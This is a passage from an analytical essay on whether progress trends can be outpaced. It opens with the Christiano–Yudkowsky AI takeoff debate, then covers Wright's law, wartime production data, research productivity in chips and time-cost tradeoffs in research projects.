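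Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to arrive much more abruptly, answered the essay in September 2021 in comments published by MIRI (2021), the research institute he co-founded. He accepts that every invention has precursors, but denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but the prototypes were not slower aeroplanes. A year before Bitcoin, no currency with nearly all of its ideas was handling a tenth as many transactions.

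A nuclear chain reaction, one of his examples, shows how a small change in a design can have a huge effect. If each neutron leads to an average of 0.999 neutrons in the next generation, a million neutrons will dwindle to about 45 after 10,000 generations. If the average is 1.001 and nothing stops the reaction, they will multiply to about 22 billion. A reactor that falls just short of the threshold of 1 therefore produces hardly any power, so nobody could have sold one earlier as a slightly worse source of power.

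Yudkowsky agrees that competing firms in a stable manufacturing industry make steady gains through many small improvements. He also agrees that if neither the technology nor the world it operates in has thresholds, people should be able to profit from a primitive version of a powerful system. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a slightly worse version is worth anything. His examples show that it can be worth almost nothing, but he picked them to make that point, so they don't show how often this happens.

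Christiano's argument also requires enough people to be working on the right approach. Even a large industry may have only a handful of people working on it, and small firms do sometimes overtake large ones that had the money and the motive to make the advance first. One could reply that the relevant field was small in such cases, but unless somebody defines the field beforehand, the argument could explain any outcome.

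Choosing the measure afterwards causes a similar problem, because a forecaster has to choose it in advance. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports Yudkowsky's point that progress may look gradual in retrospect, to people who know what to plot.

### Fields with few moving parts

If averaging over parts keeps trends smooth, technologies with few parts should progress in jumps. A superconductor, for example, is a single material and should progress less smoothly than a large ship with thousands of parts. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) finds it intuitive that trends depending on more parts would be smoother, but somewhat at odds with AI Impacts' eight trends in basic physics, which were not especially jumpy.

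According to AI Impacts, those eight trends averaged 1.0 discontinuities each, compared with 2.3 for all 38 trends in its survey. Sixteen trends in secondary features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6. This is the opposite of what averaging over parts predicts.

Basic physics is an imperfect test, because some of its measures depend on machines with many parts, such as particle accelerators. AI Impacts found no discontinuities in any of its three measures of accelerator performance. If all three are among the eight trends, the other five average 1.6 discontinuities each, which is still below the survey's average. Eight trends is a small sample, and AI Impacts mostly chose cases that looked likely to contain jumps. Even so, the result counts against averaging over parts as a general explanation.

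A field with a single part could still progress smoothly if it made many small discoveries. If the discoveries are equally large and arrive at random, at an average of m a year, the standard deviation of yearly progress is 1/√m times its average. With 100 discoveries a year, that is only 10%. More researchers would then make a trend smoother as well as faster, and the number of parts would hardly matter.

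Real costs are also too erratic for the averaging of many small, independent gains to be the whole explanation. In Farmer and Lafond's median technology, the yearly shock is about as large as the average yearly progress, which would correspond to one discovery a year. Most of their series are for chemicals and metals, so changes in energy and material prices probably cause much of the variation.

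Competition fits the results of AI Impacts' survey better. If people take easy gains as soon as they appear, jumps should be rare in the measures they are trying to improve and more common in others. AI Impacts separated measures close to a product's purpose, such as how much cotton a worker can clean in a day, from features that are merely desirable. The six measures close to a product's purpose averaged 0.3 discontinuities each, less than a tenth of the average for the secondary features.

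Ships and tall structures strongly influence this comparison, because two trends in ship size and four in structure height supplied at least 37 of the survey's 88 discontinuities. Many of these records also depended on how much somebody wanted a big ship or a tall building, and a sponsor can often make such things larger by paying for more material. These records are compatible with Christiano's argument, but they do not show that investors had already taken the large, cheap gains in the other measures.

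### What a well-funded project could gain

If many independent parts keep a trend smooth, a project should pay for work on all of them. Doubling the pace on every part would gain about one year of lead each year, and chance would barely affect the result. Even a brilliant team working on one of a hundred equally expensive parts could cut the total cost by at most 1%, worth about five weeks of progress if costs fall by 10% a year. Improving something that all the parts share, such as the software for designing them, would be more promising. The cost of doubling the pace depends on how much extra money speeds up research, which averaging does not determine.

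In the search model, spending more money means making more attempts. To expect a five-year lead, a project would have to make all the attempts that its industry would otherwise make over the next five years. If the technology's cost falls at a log rate of 0.1 a year and its γd is 3, the total number of attempts ever made would have to rise to about 4.5 times its present level. Attempts in the model don't cost more when they are rushed, so the lead would be affordable if attempts were cheap, for instance because engineers could simulate a design instead of building it.

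A project can also search more cleverly than the engineers in the model, who pick parts at random. If a design has 100 parts and one is a bad bottleneck, a project could aim every attempt at the change most likely to improve it, and so attempt that change 100 times as often for the same effort. The advantage would last until another part became the bottleneck. Removing links between parts could help for longer. If a redesign lowered γd from 3 to 2, each doubling of attempts would eventually cut costs by 29% instead of 21%.

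How large an advance can be depends on how fat the tail of the distribution is. If Jones is right that it is thin, a bigger budget will produce more small improvements but almost certainly no leap. If the tail is as fat as in Kortum's model, a sponsor could reasonably fund many unrelated ideas in the hope that one will be far better than the rest, even though most would fail.

Competition makes the choice of field more important than the size of the budget. In a crowded field, other firms will already have made the cheap improvements, so a sponsor trying to get ahead will mostly find ones that cost more than the market would pay. The best chances of a large, cheap advance are in measures that matter to the sponsor but not to customers, or in approaches that few people have tried.

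A large, cheap advance may also be possible when a technology is of little use below some threshold, because rivals have little reason to build versions that fall short of it. But the project must still pay for all the work leading up to the threshold, and the final jump may be cheap only compared with that work. If the money runs out early, the sponsor may have nothing worth using. The sponsor would therefore need evidence of where the threshold lies, such as a physical calculation or a small experiment, before committing a large budget.

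## Whether progress follows the calendar or the effort spent

A technology may improve steadily because the effort behind it grows steadily. If an industry makes 30% more units every year, or pays for 7% more research, that growth alone might produce a constant rate of improvement. A sponsor who multiplied the effort could then get ahead of the trend. If progress follows the calendar instead, the extra spending would achieve very little. Effort has grown so steadily in most industries that it is hard to tell which is true.

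### Sahal's identity

Lafond and colleagues credit Devendra Sahal with first pointing out, in 1979, that Moore's law and Wright's law are equivalent when production grows steadily. To see why, suppose yearly production grows at a constant log rate r, so that it is q₀·e^(rt) in year t. If it has always grown at that rate, all production up to year t adds up to

Q(t) = (q₀/r)·e^(rt)

Cumulative production therefore grows at the same rate as yearly production. Under Wright's law, cost is c₀·(Q/Q₀)^ω. If Q₀ is cumulative production in year 0, then Q/Q₀ is e^(rt), and

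c(t) = c₀·e^(ωrt)

This is Moore's law with μ = ω·r, a relation known as Sahal's identity. Time appears in the formula only because production grows with time. Lafond and colleagues found that μ was close to ω·r for most technologies in their data.

If a product's yearly output grows by 30% and its learning rate is 20%, then r is ln 1.3, or 0.262, and ω is −0.322. Multiplying them gives −0.084, so the cost falls by about 8% a year.

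In five years, cumulative production grows by a factor of 1.3⁵, or 3.7, and the unit cost falls by 34%. To be five years ahead at any date, the industry must therefore have made 3.7 times as many units by then as it otherwise would have. To gain that lead over five years, a sponsor would have to raise the growth of cumulative production from 30% to 69% a year. The industry would make 4.7 times as many units during those years as planned, but their total cost would be only 3.4 times as high because the later units would be cheaper.

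The lead would also shrink if production then went back to its original schedule. A five-year lead would fall to about two years after another five years, because the extra units would be a smaller and smaller share of all the units ever made. The cost would keep falling throughout, but more slowly than under the old trend.

Separating the two laws requires technologies whose production grew unevenly or hardly at all, and the evidence is mixed. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Christopher Magee and others showing that costs fell exponentially, as Moore's law implies, even in fields where experience, measured by yearly patents, did not grow exponentially. Lafond and colleagues also cite a study that found large improvements in technologies not yet in commercial production. But a 2008 comparison by Alberth found that Wright's law forecast costs far better than a time trend did.

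A good fit to Wright's law can also be misleading, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) illustrates this with a model by Nordhaus. In the example above, suppose that experience has no effect and cost falls by 8% a year however much is produced. If sales rise by 1% for each 1% fall in price, and by about another 19% a year for other reasons, production will still grow by about 30% a year. A graph of cost against cumulative production would again show a learning rate of 20%, but a sponsor who relied on it and bought several times as many units would gain no lead.

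### Production in the Second World War

It is easiest to test whether production lowers costs when output rises and falls for reasons unrelated to price. American arms production in the Second World War nearly meets this condition. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and battlefield needs largely determined what the armed forces ordered. In 1940, price was one of twelve criteria for placing contracts. By March 1942 the War Production Board had dropped price and used only three criteria: fast delivery, saving the best factories for the most difficult items, and choosing firms that needed little extra machinery.

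Output was also far from exponential. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached a peak of 400 a month by September and had cut production drastically by the following spring. Cumulative production then grew slowly, so its effect can be estimated separately from that of time. The hours of work needed per car kept falling after the peak, and they lie close to a straight line when plotted against cumulative production on logarithmic scales.

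Lafond and colleagues assembled three sets of data. One gives the monthly labour hours per unit for 152 products, most of them aircraft made at particular factories. Another gives an early and a late unit cost for 523 kinds of munitions, using a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the National Archives. The last consists of monthly price indices for ten categories of War Department contracts, seven of which went into the main estimate. They then fitted the equation

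change in log cost = α + β × (change in log cumulative production)

Here β is the effect of experience, and α is the change that happens each month regardless of how much a factory makes. In the labour data, the logarithm of cumulative production rose by an average of 0.201 a month and β was −0.217, so experience accounts for a fall of 0.044 a month. Time accounts for another 0.022 a month, a third of the total.

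| Data | Monthly fall in cost | Monthly growth of cumulative production | Share of the fall assigned to experience | Share assigned to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 products | 6.6% | 20.1% | 67% | 33% |
| Unit costs, 523 products | 0.8% | 7.4% | 40% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 3.5% | 46% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and time mattered about equally. The version in an economic history journal, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), keeps that conclusion.

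An equal split between time and production makes a lead much more expensive than Wright's law alone implies. In the earlier example, cost falls by 8% a year while production grows by 30%. If half of that fall comes with time, each doubling of production lowers cost by only half as much as it seemed to. A sponsor can't speed up the half that comes with time, so the whole lead has to come from extra production. If s is the share that comes with time, a five-year lead requires cumulative production to be 1.3^(5/(1−s)) times its normal level.

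| Share of the fall that comes with time | Cumulative production needed for a five-year lead |
|---|---|
| None | 3.7 times normal |
| A third | 7 times |
| Half | 14 times |
| 60% | 27 times |
| All | No amount is enough |

It is not obvious which row applies to a peacetime industry. Cumulative production in the labour data grew at a rate that would multiply it about elevenfold in a year. If it had grown 30% a year, with the same α and β, time would account for about four fifths of the fall instead of a third. But the wartime α is unlikely to carry over to peacetime. It includes anything that improved all the products together, such as new machinery and federal research, both of which expanded rapidly during the war. Those cost money, and a sponsor could have bought more of them. So if the estimates are right, the share assigned to time is an upper limit on the part of the fall that no kind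 of effort could have sped up.

Some of the estimates are shaky. Nobody knows how much experience each manufacturer had before the war, so Lafond and colleagues estimated it for broad categories. For example, they estimated that the country had made about 60,000 aircraft before the war and 300,000 during it, so they credited every model with earlier production equal to 20% of its wartime total. Other plausible guesses about prewar experience often attribute more of the fall to time, though no more than about 70%. In the contract data, the effect of experience disappears if each category has its own time trend, but the margin of error is wide enough to include the original estimate. The results for labour hours hold up under the same check.

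Labour hours have a different weakness, in that they can fall when a factory installs more machines. Lafond and colleagues cite a study of Liberty ships, the standard American cargo ships of the war, which found that extra equipment explained most of the improvement that earlier researchers had attributed to experience. Lafond and colleagues also had no monthly figures for research spending. Finally, wartime factories mostly made fixed designs in large numbers. Boeing's B-17 bomber, for example, changed little after the first 134 of the nearly 7,000 in the study. Experience may matter less when a technology improves through a series of new designs, as chips do.

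### The research behind a constant pace

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) studied research effort rather than production. They define research productivity as a technology's yearly percentage growth divided by the number of researchers working on it. For chips, they treated growth as a constant 35% a year since 1971, which is the log growth rate of a measure that doubles every two years.

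To count the researchers, they added up the research and development spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip equipment, then divided the total by the average income of American men with a university degree. This gives the number of such people the money could have hired. This effective number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 7% a year. Since chips improved at a constant rate over that period, research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its original level.

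Dividing by wages has two advantages over counting researchers. It includes spending on equipment, and it gives less weight to less able researchers, as long as firms pay them less.

Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern elsewhere. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields and at a similar rate for cancer and heart disease. In the American economy as a whole, the effective number of researchers has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, but total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it, has not grown any faster.

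The measured rise in research effort on chips depends on which spending is counted, and how. Weighting each firm's budget by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors gives an 8-fold rise, while a broader count gives 26-fold. Intel and AMD's combined spending rose 352-fold, mostly because Intel was a new company in 1971, with 0.4% of the industry's research spending.

In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) object, among other things, to how Bloom and colleagues define an idea. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors to a chip, instead of a fixed percentage, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold. Bloom and colleagues answer that they are interested in exponential growth and that ideas have no natural unit. A fixed percentage is the right choice for explaining why a trend stays straight on a logarithmic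 scale.

The objections to the count of researchers matter more here. Guzey and colleagues show how four assumptions could turn the 18-fold rise into a fall by half:

1. Counting only semiconductor research reduces 18 to 8, as Bloom and colleagues themselves found.
2. Chip companies now also work on sensors, solar cells and other devices, which might reduce 8 to 4.
3. The most gifted engineers may have left for software, which might reduce 4 to 1.
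4. Large old firms may be half as good at turning research into products, which might reduce 1 to 0.5.

They chose the last three numbers for illustration and think it extremely unlikely that the effort stayed constant. Under the fourth assumption, old firms waste more of their research. That would be a fall in research productivity, not a mistake in counting effort, although the ideas themselves may be no harder to find.

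The argument about talent is harder to dismiss, because pay may not reflect ability. In 1976 Steve Wozniak, later a co-founder of Apple, earned $25,000 a year as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, only 22% more than the average male graduate. Yet by his own account he could design computers with half as many chips as those on sale. If many such people left the industry, wage data would barely show the loss. Bloom and colleagues replied by asking whether anyone believes that the number of equally able researchers working on Moore's law was the same in 1975 and 2005. That is a good reason to think the effort rose, but it doesn't show by how much.

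The blog Nintil rechecked the data and questioned whether all of these companies belong in it. Broadcom, for example, may never have made a chip that appears on a graph of Moore's law. Nintil therefore counted only the equipment makers and TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips designed by others, and found that their effective number of researchers still rose about 8-fold between 1995 and 2015. TSMC was young in 1995, so part of that rise may reflect its growth at the expense of other firms. Even so, no reasonable count in either source shows constant effort.

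Rising effort does not prove that the effort was necessary. Bloom and colleagues assume a constant rate of progress for chips and divide it by a growing number of researchers, so the result has to fall. If the number of transistors on a chip would have doubled every two years regardless of spending, growing sales would still have paid for more researchers, and the calculation would have given the same 18-fold decline. Firms probably didn't spend so much for nothing, but each may have spent more to keep up with its rivals, even if all of them together could have spent less without slowing progress.

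### What rising research effort implies for a lead

Bloom and colleagues think that ideas get harder to find as research progresses. Nintil writes this kind of explanation as an equation, which in slightly different notation is

growth rate of A = k·S/A^h

where A is the level of the technology, S is the number of researchers, k is a constant and h measures how quickly progress gets harder. For growth to stay constant, S has to grow h times as fast as A. If A grows by 35% a year and S by 7%, h is about 0.2.

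The equation also implies that A^h increases in proportion to the research done. The equation is therefore a version of Wright's law, with cumulative research in place of cumulative production. Sahal's identity applies again, so if the number of researchers grows exponentially, the technology improves exponentially in time.

On this model, getting ahead would take surprisingly little extra research. Cumulative research grows by about 7% a year, so five years of progress requires only 40% more than has been done so far. To get five years ahead within five years, the chip industry would have to do about 2.4 times the research it had planned for that period. The dispute over whose spending to count has little effect on this multiple, which would be 2.3 if effort has risen 8-fold since 1971 and 3.0 if it has risen 352-fold.

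So although ideas have become much harder to find, the model still allows for a lead. It assumes that research causes the progress, and that 2.4 times as many researchers can do 2.4 times as much in the same five years. If the crowding parameter (λ) is below 1, they will do less than that.

Chip makers' own research doesn't explain all of their progress, because they also benefit from discoveries in other fields, such as materials science. Bloom and colleagues note that these discoveries would raise measured research productivity, so they can't account for the decline the study found. But a chip maker that doubles its own budget doesn't double the rate of discovery in other fields. If those discoveries are essential, the budget needed for a five-year lead will be larger than the model's estimate, and past a certain point more money will not help.

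### Calendar years and chip investment

The calendar may matter more for chips than the research figures imply, though the evidence for this is an informal comparison. In December 2025 AI Futures, a group that forecasts AI development, published a model that accounts for changes in investment. In an online discussion of it, one participant argued that a straight line over time would forecast better for now, and that anyone who had forecast chips from investment in 1990 would probably have done badly.

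The participant supported this with graphs of chip progress up to 2010. Progress followed calendar years most closely, cumulative investment slightly less closely, and the industry's yearly revenue and investment much less closely. Shifting investment by three years to allow for its delayed effect made no important difference.

Another participant asked why a moderate change in investment would not shift the trend if a very large change would disrupt it. The suggested answer was that some steps must happen in order. A disk maker, for example, has to build a prototype before testing it. If each round of design and testing takes two years and doubles the number of transistors, the count will double every two years as long as the industry can afford each round. Spending 50% more might make the rounds easier without making them shorter, while a severe cut would delay them.

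Each round of research might need more researchers than the last, as Bloom and colleagues found, and still take the same time, so progress could follow the calendar even as the effort grows. A sponsor who paid for the next five rounds' researchers all at once would not get five rounds of progress, because most of the researchers would have nothing to work on until earlier rounds were finished. The money would be better spent on shortening each round, for instance by building test equipment that gives results in weeks instead of months.

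Another possible explanation from the discussion is that the trend stays straight because opposing effects roughly cancel out. Some things make chip progress harder over time and others make it easier, since faster computers help engineers design better chips. If this explanation is right, extra investment might still bring a lead, and the close fit between progress and the calendar would be partly a coincidence.

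The evidence that progress follows the calendar is very weak. The AI model Claude generated at least one of the graphs, and the participant gave no margins of error. The result covers one technology and is affected by the choice of 2010 as the last year. The participant expected cumulative investment to fit better after 2010, but only because investment slowed when Moore's law did, which would be another case of progress driving spending.

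Even with good data, a slightly better fit to either time or cumulative investment would mean little. Both rise smoothly, so graphs of progress against each will look similar. Investment figures also contain errors, unlike dates, and those errors worsen the fit even if investment is the true cause.

Missing early data could have a larger effect. Suppose yearly investment has always grown by 10%. Cumulative investment then also grows by 10% a year and equals 11 times the latest year's spending. If the data leave out everything before a certain year, cumulative investment appears to more than double in the second year recorded. Its growth then appears to slow each year, although actual investment kept growing at 10%. Chip progress would seem to need less and less investment for each doubling, as one participant noticed in the graph, and this alone would make calendar years fit better.

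A better test would use years when chip investment rose or fell sharply for outside reasons, such as a recession. If transistor counts fell below their earlier trend a few years after each slump and rose above it a few years after each boom, that would be evidence that spending determines the rate of progress. If they stayed on trend in both cases, a sponsor would have good reason to doubt that a larger budget could produce the next generation of chips much sooner.

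## What it costs to finish research and development sooner

Even when extra spending speeds up a technology, each further month saved may cost more than the one before. The economists Merton Peck and Frederic Scherer took up this possibility in a 1962 book on American weapons programmes, after hearing a similar suggestion at Bell Telephone Laboratories. As Scherer (2011) recalls in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, they saw three ways for a project to save time, all of which waste some money: assign more people to each task, begin later steps before the earlier ones have delivered their results, or try several rival approaches at once.

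Business strategy researchers call the extra cost of doing the same work in less time "time compression diseconomies." *The timing of resource development and sustainable competitive advantage* (Pacheco-de-Almeida and Zemsky, 2007) defines the term to mean that the faster a firm develops a resource, the greater the cost.

### Larger teams and earlier starts

A larger team spends more of its time on coordination. Suppose each member uses 2% of their working hours to keep up with each other member. In a team of ten, coordination takes 18% of everyone's time, and the team does the work of 8.2 people who don't have to coordinate. In a team of twenty, it takes 38%, and the team does the work of 12.4. Doubling the staff raises output by only 51%, so each piece of work costs about a third more. Beyond 26 people, each additional person reduces the team's total output.

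New people also need training. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of an operating system at IBM in the 1960s, proposed what programmers now call Brooks's law: adding people to a late software project makes it later. Suppose ten engineers have two months of work left when ten newcomers join them. For two months the newcomers produce nothing and take up half of the engineers' time. Half of the work is then left, and the twenty people need another two weeks to finish it. The project ends two weeks later than it would have without the newcomers, and uses 50 person-months of labour instead of 20.

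If the engineers had twelve months of work left, adding the same newcomers would be worthwhile. The project would finish in seven and a half months, though it would take 150 person-months instead of 120. Brooks's law is therefore a warning against hiring late, and is little help in judging what a project could gain by starting with more people.

Starting a step before the previous one is finished wastes money if the earlier step's results change what the next one requires. Suppose a manufacturer has a prototype that must pass a six-month test, and needs $10 million of factory tools to produce it. If it orders the tools when the test begins and the prototype passes, production starts six months earlier. If the prototype fails, the manufacturer has to scrap the tools and order new ones, and gains no time. With a 30% chance of failure, it saves 4.2 months on average and wastes $3 million, or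 about $0.7 million for each month saved. A new product is more likely to fail than a familiar one, and with a 60% chance of failure, each month saved costs $2.5 million.

### Ten approaches to one problem

Many projects are slow because nobody knows which approach will work. Thomas Edison is said to have tested 1,600 materials for the filament of his electric lamp. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, worked out what it costs to test such candidates at the same time instead of one after another. His basic model doesn't rely on larger teams being less efficient.

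In the model, a project can try N approaches. Each succeeds with probability p and fails with probability q = 1 − p, regardless of what happens to the others. Each costs the same and takes one period, and a single success solves the problem. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

P = 1 − q^N

With ten approaches that each have a 20% chance, P is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 0.89. If the project runs all ten together, it pays for all ten and has its answer after one period. If it runs them in sequence, it pays for the second only if the first fails, which has a probability of 0.8, and for the third only if the first two fail. Its expected cost, counting one approach as one unit, is

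1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁹ = 4.5

Each unit of spending pays for one period of work, so trying the approaches one at a time takes 4.5 periods on average until the project succeeds or runs out of approaches. Trying them all at once costs 2.2 times as much and is 4.5 times as fast.

There are schedules in between. If the project divides its approaches equally over T rounds and stops after the first round with a success, the expected cost is

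(N/T) × (1 − q^N)/(1 − q^(N/T))

and the expected time is the same expression without the N/T at the front.

| Schedule | Expected cost | Expected time | Longest possible time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 4.5 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Two at a time | 5.0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Five at a time | 6.6 | 1.3 | 2 |
| All ten together | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1 |

The first savings in time cost less than later ones. Running two approaches at a time instead of one cuts the expected time by 44% and adds 11% to the expected cost. Going from five at a time to all ten cuts the expected time by only 25% and adds 51% to the expected cost. A graph of cost against time gets steeper as the time gets shorter, a shape economists call convex. Scherer proved that the curve has this shape for equal rounds of any size.

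The curve ends at one period. A sponsor with a hundred times the money could make success more likely by adding approaches, but could not get an answer any sooner. The model assumes that each approach takes a fixed time, and real ones often do too. An entry in the *Palgrave Encyclopedia of Strategic Management* lists cycle time among the features that make it costly to build up a resource quickly.

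The extra cost of a fast project depends on how certain its sponsor wants to be of success. Scherer compared running all the approaches in one period with spreading them over 25 periods, for values of p between 0.01 and 0.5.

| Chance of success demanded | Cost of one period compared with 25 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 times |
| 80% | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 2.5 times |
| 95% | 3.0 times |
| 99% | 4.3 times |

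A project whose approaches each have a one-in-five chance of working needs 21 of them, instead of ten, to raise its chance of success from 89% to 99%. If each approach costs one unit, running them all at once raises the total cost from 10 units to 21. Running them one at a time and stopping at the first success raises the expected cost only from 4.5 units to 5.0, because the project rarely reaches the last eleven. A government that wants a result both early and with near certainty therefore pays for many approaches that a more patient sponsor would never have started.

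Scherer then relaxed his assumptions. If some approaches are more promising than others, researchers who try them one at a time will start with the best and usually finish early anyway, so spending more would save them less time. If each failure teaches researchers something about the next attempt, the extra cost of speed grows, because researchers who start every approach on the same day can't use the results of one to plan another.

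Running approaches together can also have benefits. Teams that work side by side may exchange ideas, and a large programme may get better terms for equipment. Scherer thought these benefits could make a very slow project more expensive than a moderately slow one, but he doubted that they would outweigh the cost of haste at every speed. He admitted that there was little evidence either way. The sponsor may also gain from extra successes, since ten approaches run together produce two on average and the sponsor can choose the better one.

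A sponsor can get most of the saving from trying approaches in sequence without waiting long. In his 2011 paper, Scherer calculated the profit from approaches that each had a 1% chance of success. Spreading them over two rounds was much more profitable than running them all in one, while a third and fourth round added little. In the example with ten approaches, two rounds of five cut the cost by a third on average and lengthen the project by an average of a third of a period.

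So when it is uncertain which approach will work, finishing sooner costs more, but only by a modest factor. Even a sponsor who wanted to be 99% sure of success and to finish in one period instead of up to 25 would pay about four times as much. If a field stayed on its trend only because it ran its experiments in sequence, a rich sponsor could get ahead of the trend quite easily.

### Cases where the faster plan is cheaper

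General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, told a meeting in the early 1960s that the quickest approach was also the least expensive. Scherer thought Schriever had overheads in mind. A project that employs a thousand people must pay them until it ends, whether or not they have enough to do, so it costs more if it takes longer.

Peck and Scherer had allowed for this. Their curve of cost against duration slopes upwards for very slow projects, where each extra month adds overheads, and downwards for faster ones, where each month saved adds to the cost. A project is cheapest at a duration between the two, so Schriever would be right about any project that takes longer than that.

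A project can also be slow and expensive because it tries too few approaches. Richard Nelson, an economist who had worked at the RAND Corporation, gave the example in 1961 of an air force that wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. The test has a 0.4 probability of showing a good design, which then needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise the design is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months.

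With one prototype, the expected cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100, or $90 million, and the expected time is 58 months. With two prototypes at once, the chance of at least one good design rises to 0.64. The air force pays $10 million more for prototypes but saves $12 million on average later, so the expected cost falls to $88 million. The expected time also falls, to 50.8 months. A third prototype would shorten the expected time to 46.5 months but raise the expected cost to $90.8 million.

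Scherer answered that Nelson had left out a slower strategy, in which the air force would build one prototype, abandon it if it proved poor, and then build another, up to a limit of three. That would cost $80.4 million on average and take 65.7 months. Building two prototypes at once would take about 15 months less but cost $7.6 million more. Among well-chosen plans, then, finishing sooner does cost more. But an air force that had settled on a single prototype could save both time and money by switching to a better plan.

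### Estimates from real projects

The curve is hard to measure because nobody carries out the same project twice at different speeds, and the existing estimates differ. *The origins of time compression diseconomies* (Srikanth, Anand and Stan, 2021) describes these diseconomies as well known in the strategy literature but notes that researchers had paid little attention to demonstrating them.

Researchers usually state the result as a time-cost elasticity, the percentage by which a project's cost rises when its duration is cut by one percent. If the elasticity has the same value ε at every speed, then

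cost = constant × duration^(−ε)

and halving the duration multiplies the total cost by 2^ε.

If ε is 1.5, for example, finishing 10% sooner raises the cost by about 17%. One way to estimate ε is to ask managers what a project would have cost at other speeds. Each manager compares speeds for the same project, so its difficulty doesn't change. But the answers are only the managers' beliefs, and nobody can check them because the other plans were never carried out.

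Teece (1977), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, studied 20 projects in which firms built factories abroad with American technology. Finishing sooner cost more, and the same percentage cut in time raised costs by a larger percentage for large projects, for larger firms and for technology that no one had yet used commercially. The finding about new technology matters most for a project meant to get ahead of a trend, since such a project will nearly always depend on something untried.

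In *The time-cost tradeoff in Research and Development* (1989), Graves reviewed earlier work and found that theory generally predicted a convex curve of cost against duration, and that the empirical results supported it. Those results showed, for example, that cutting a project's duration by 1% may raise its cost by 1% to 2%. At those elasticities, halving the duration multiplies the cost by two to four.

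A much larger study found nearly the opposite. In *Time compression (dis)economies*, Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (2018) estimated elasticities for 459 oil and gas investment projects around the world between 1997 and 2010. About 88% of the projects had a negative elasticity, which means they could have been both faster and cheaper. Finishing one month sooner would have saved an average of $6.3 million per project. For the other 12%, finishing sooner would have cost more.

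One explanation is that ordinary projects waste much time. Crews wait for permits, parts arrive in the wrong order, and managers put off decisions while overheads continue. These projects would be on the part of Peck and Scherer's curve where Schriever was right. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida favour this view, and some of their other results fit it. Projects handled speed more efficiently if their firms were larger, had more experienced managers or invested more in research, and if the host country was richer and politically more stable. All of these should reduce waste.

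But a project that runs into trouble becomes both late and expensive. If drillers meet unexpectedly hard rock, the project may take an extra year and cost another $100 million. In the data, the longer project is the more expensive one, but the rock caused both the delay and the extra cost, so an order to finish a year earlier would not have saved that money. A study can adjust for the size, type and location of each project, but not easily for bad luck that nobody recorded.

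Comparisons between projects can be badly misleading for this reason. Lichtenberg (1988), in *IR&D Project Data and Theories of R&D Investment*, looked at a database of thousands of research projects that American defence contractors had partly funded themselves. In basic research, a project that lasted 1% longer used 1.27% more labour. Longer projects were mostly more ambitious, so this doesn't mean that a project could have saved 1.27% of its labour by finishing 1% sooner. Lichtenberg presented the figure only as a description of the data. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida tried to measure the effect of speed itself, which is harder, and how far to trust their 88% depends on how completely they separated that effect from the effect of difficulty.

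Managers' own estimates are likely to err in the other direction. A manager asked what it would cost to finish a project six months earlier will probably start from a competent plan, with no idle crews or lost paperwork. That answer measures the cost of rushing a well-run project, while the oil and gas data show how projects actually ran. The same project could have a positive elasticity under the best available plan and a negative one under the plan the firm followed.

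Building an oil platform or pipeline also differs from research because the company knows roughly what it is going to build. It doesn't have to try ten approaches at once in case nine fail, and it seldom has to start a step before it knows what the step requires. In Teece's projects, unfamiliar technology made speed more expensive. So although the 88% is good evidence that large organisations waste time, it is weak evidence that research would cost less if it were hurried.

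### Crowding in a whole field

A sponsor who wants to get ahead of a technology's trend may have to speed up an entire field instead of one project. Economists describe the cost of this with the crowding parameter, λ. If S researchers work in a field at the same time, their combined rate of progress is proportional to

S^λ

Doubling the number of researchers doubles progress when λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.41 when λ is 0.5. Economists call this effect "stepping on toes", and it occurs because researchers duplicate one another's work, compete for the same equipment or take on less promising questions.

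To do the same research in half the time, a field must progress twice as fast, so it needs 2^(1/λ) times as many researchers. It employs them for half as long. The total cost is therefore multiplied by

2^(1/λ) / 2 = 2^(1/λ − 1)

If λ is 0.5, finishing in half the time takes four times as many researchers, so the research costs twice as much. The elasticity of cost with respect to time is 1/λ − 1, which can be compared with the estimates for single projects. An elasticity between 1 and 2 corresponds to a λ between 1/2 and 1/3.

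Crowding also changes the estimate for chips. On the figures of Bloom and colleagues, the chip industry could get five years ahead within five years by doing 2.4 times the research it had planned, provided that λ is 1. For other values, if the number of researchers grows by 7% a year and the sponsor multiplies it by the same factor every year, that factor has to be

(1 + e^(0.35λ))^(1/λ)

| λ | Researchers needed to double the pace | Cost of the same research in half the time | Research needed for a five-year lead in chips |
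|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 1 times | 2.4 times planned |
| 0.75 | 2.5 times | 1.3 times | 3.0 times planned |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 4.8 times planned |
| 0.25 | 16 times | 8 times | 19 times planned |

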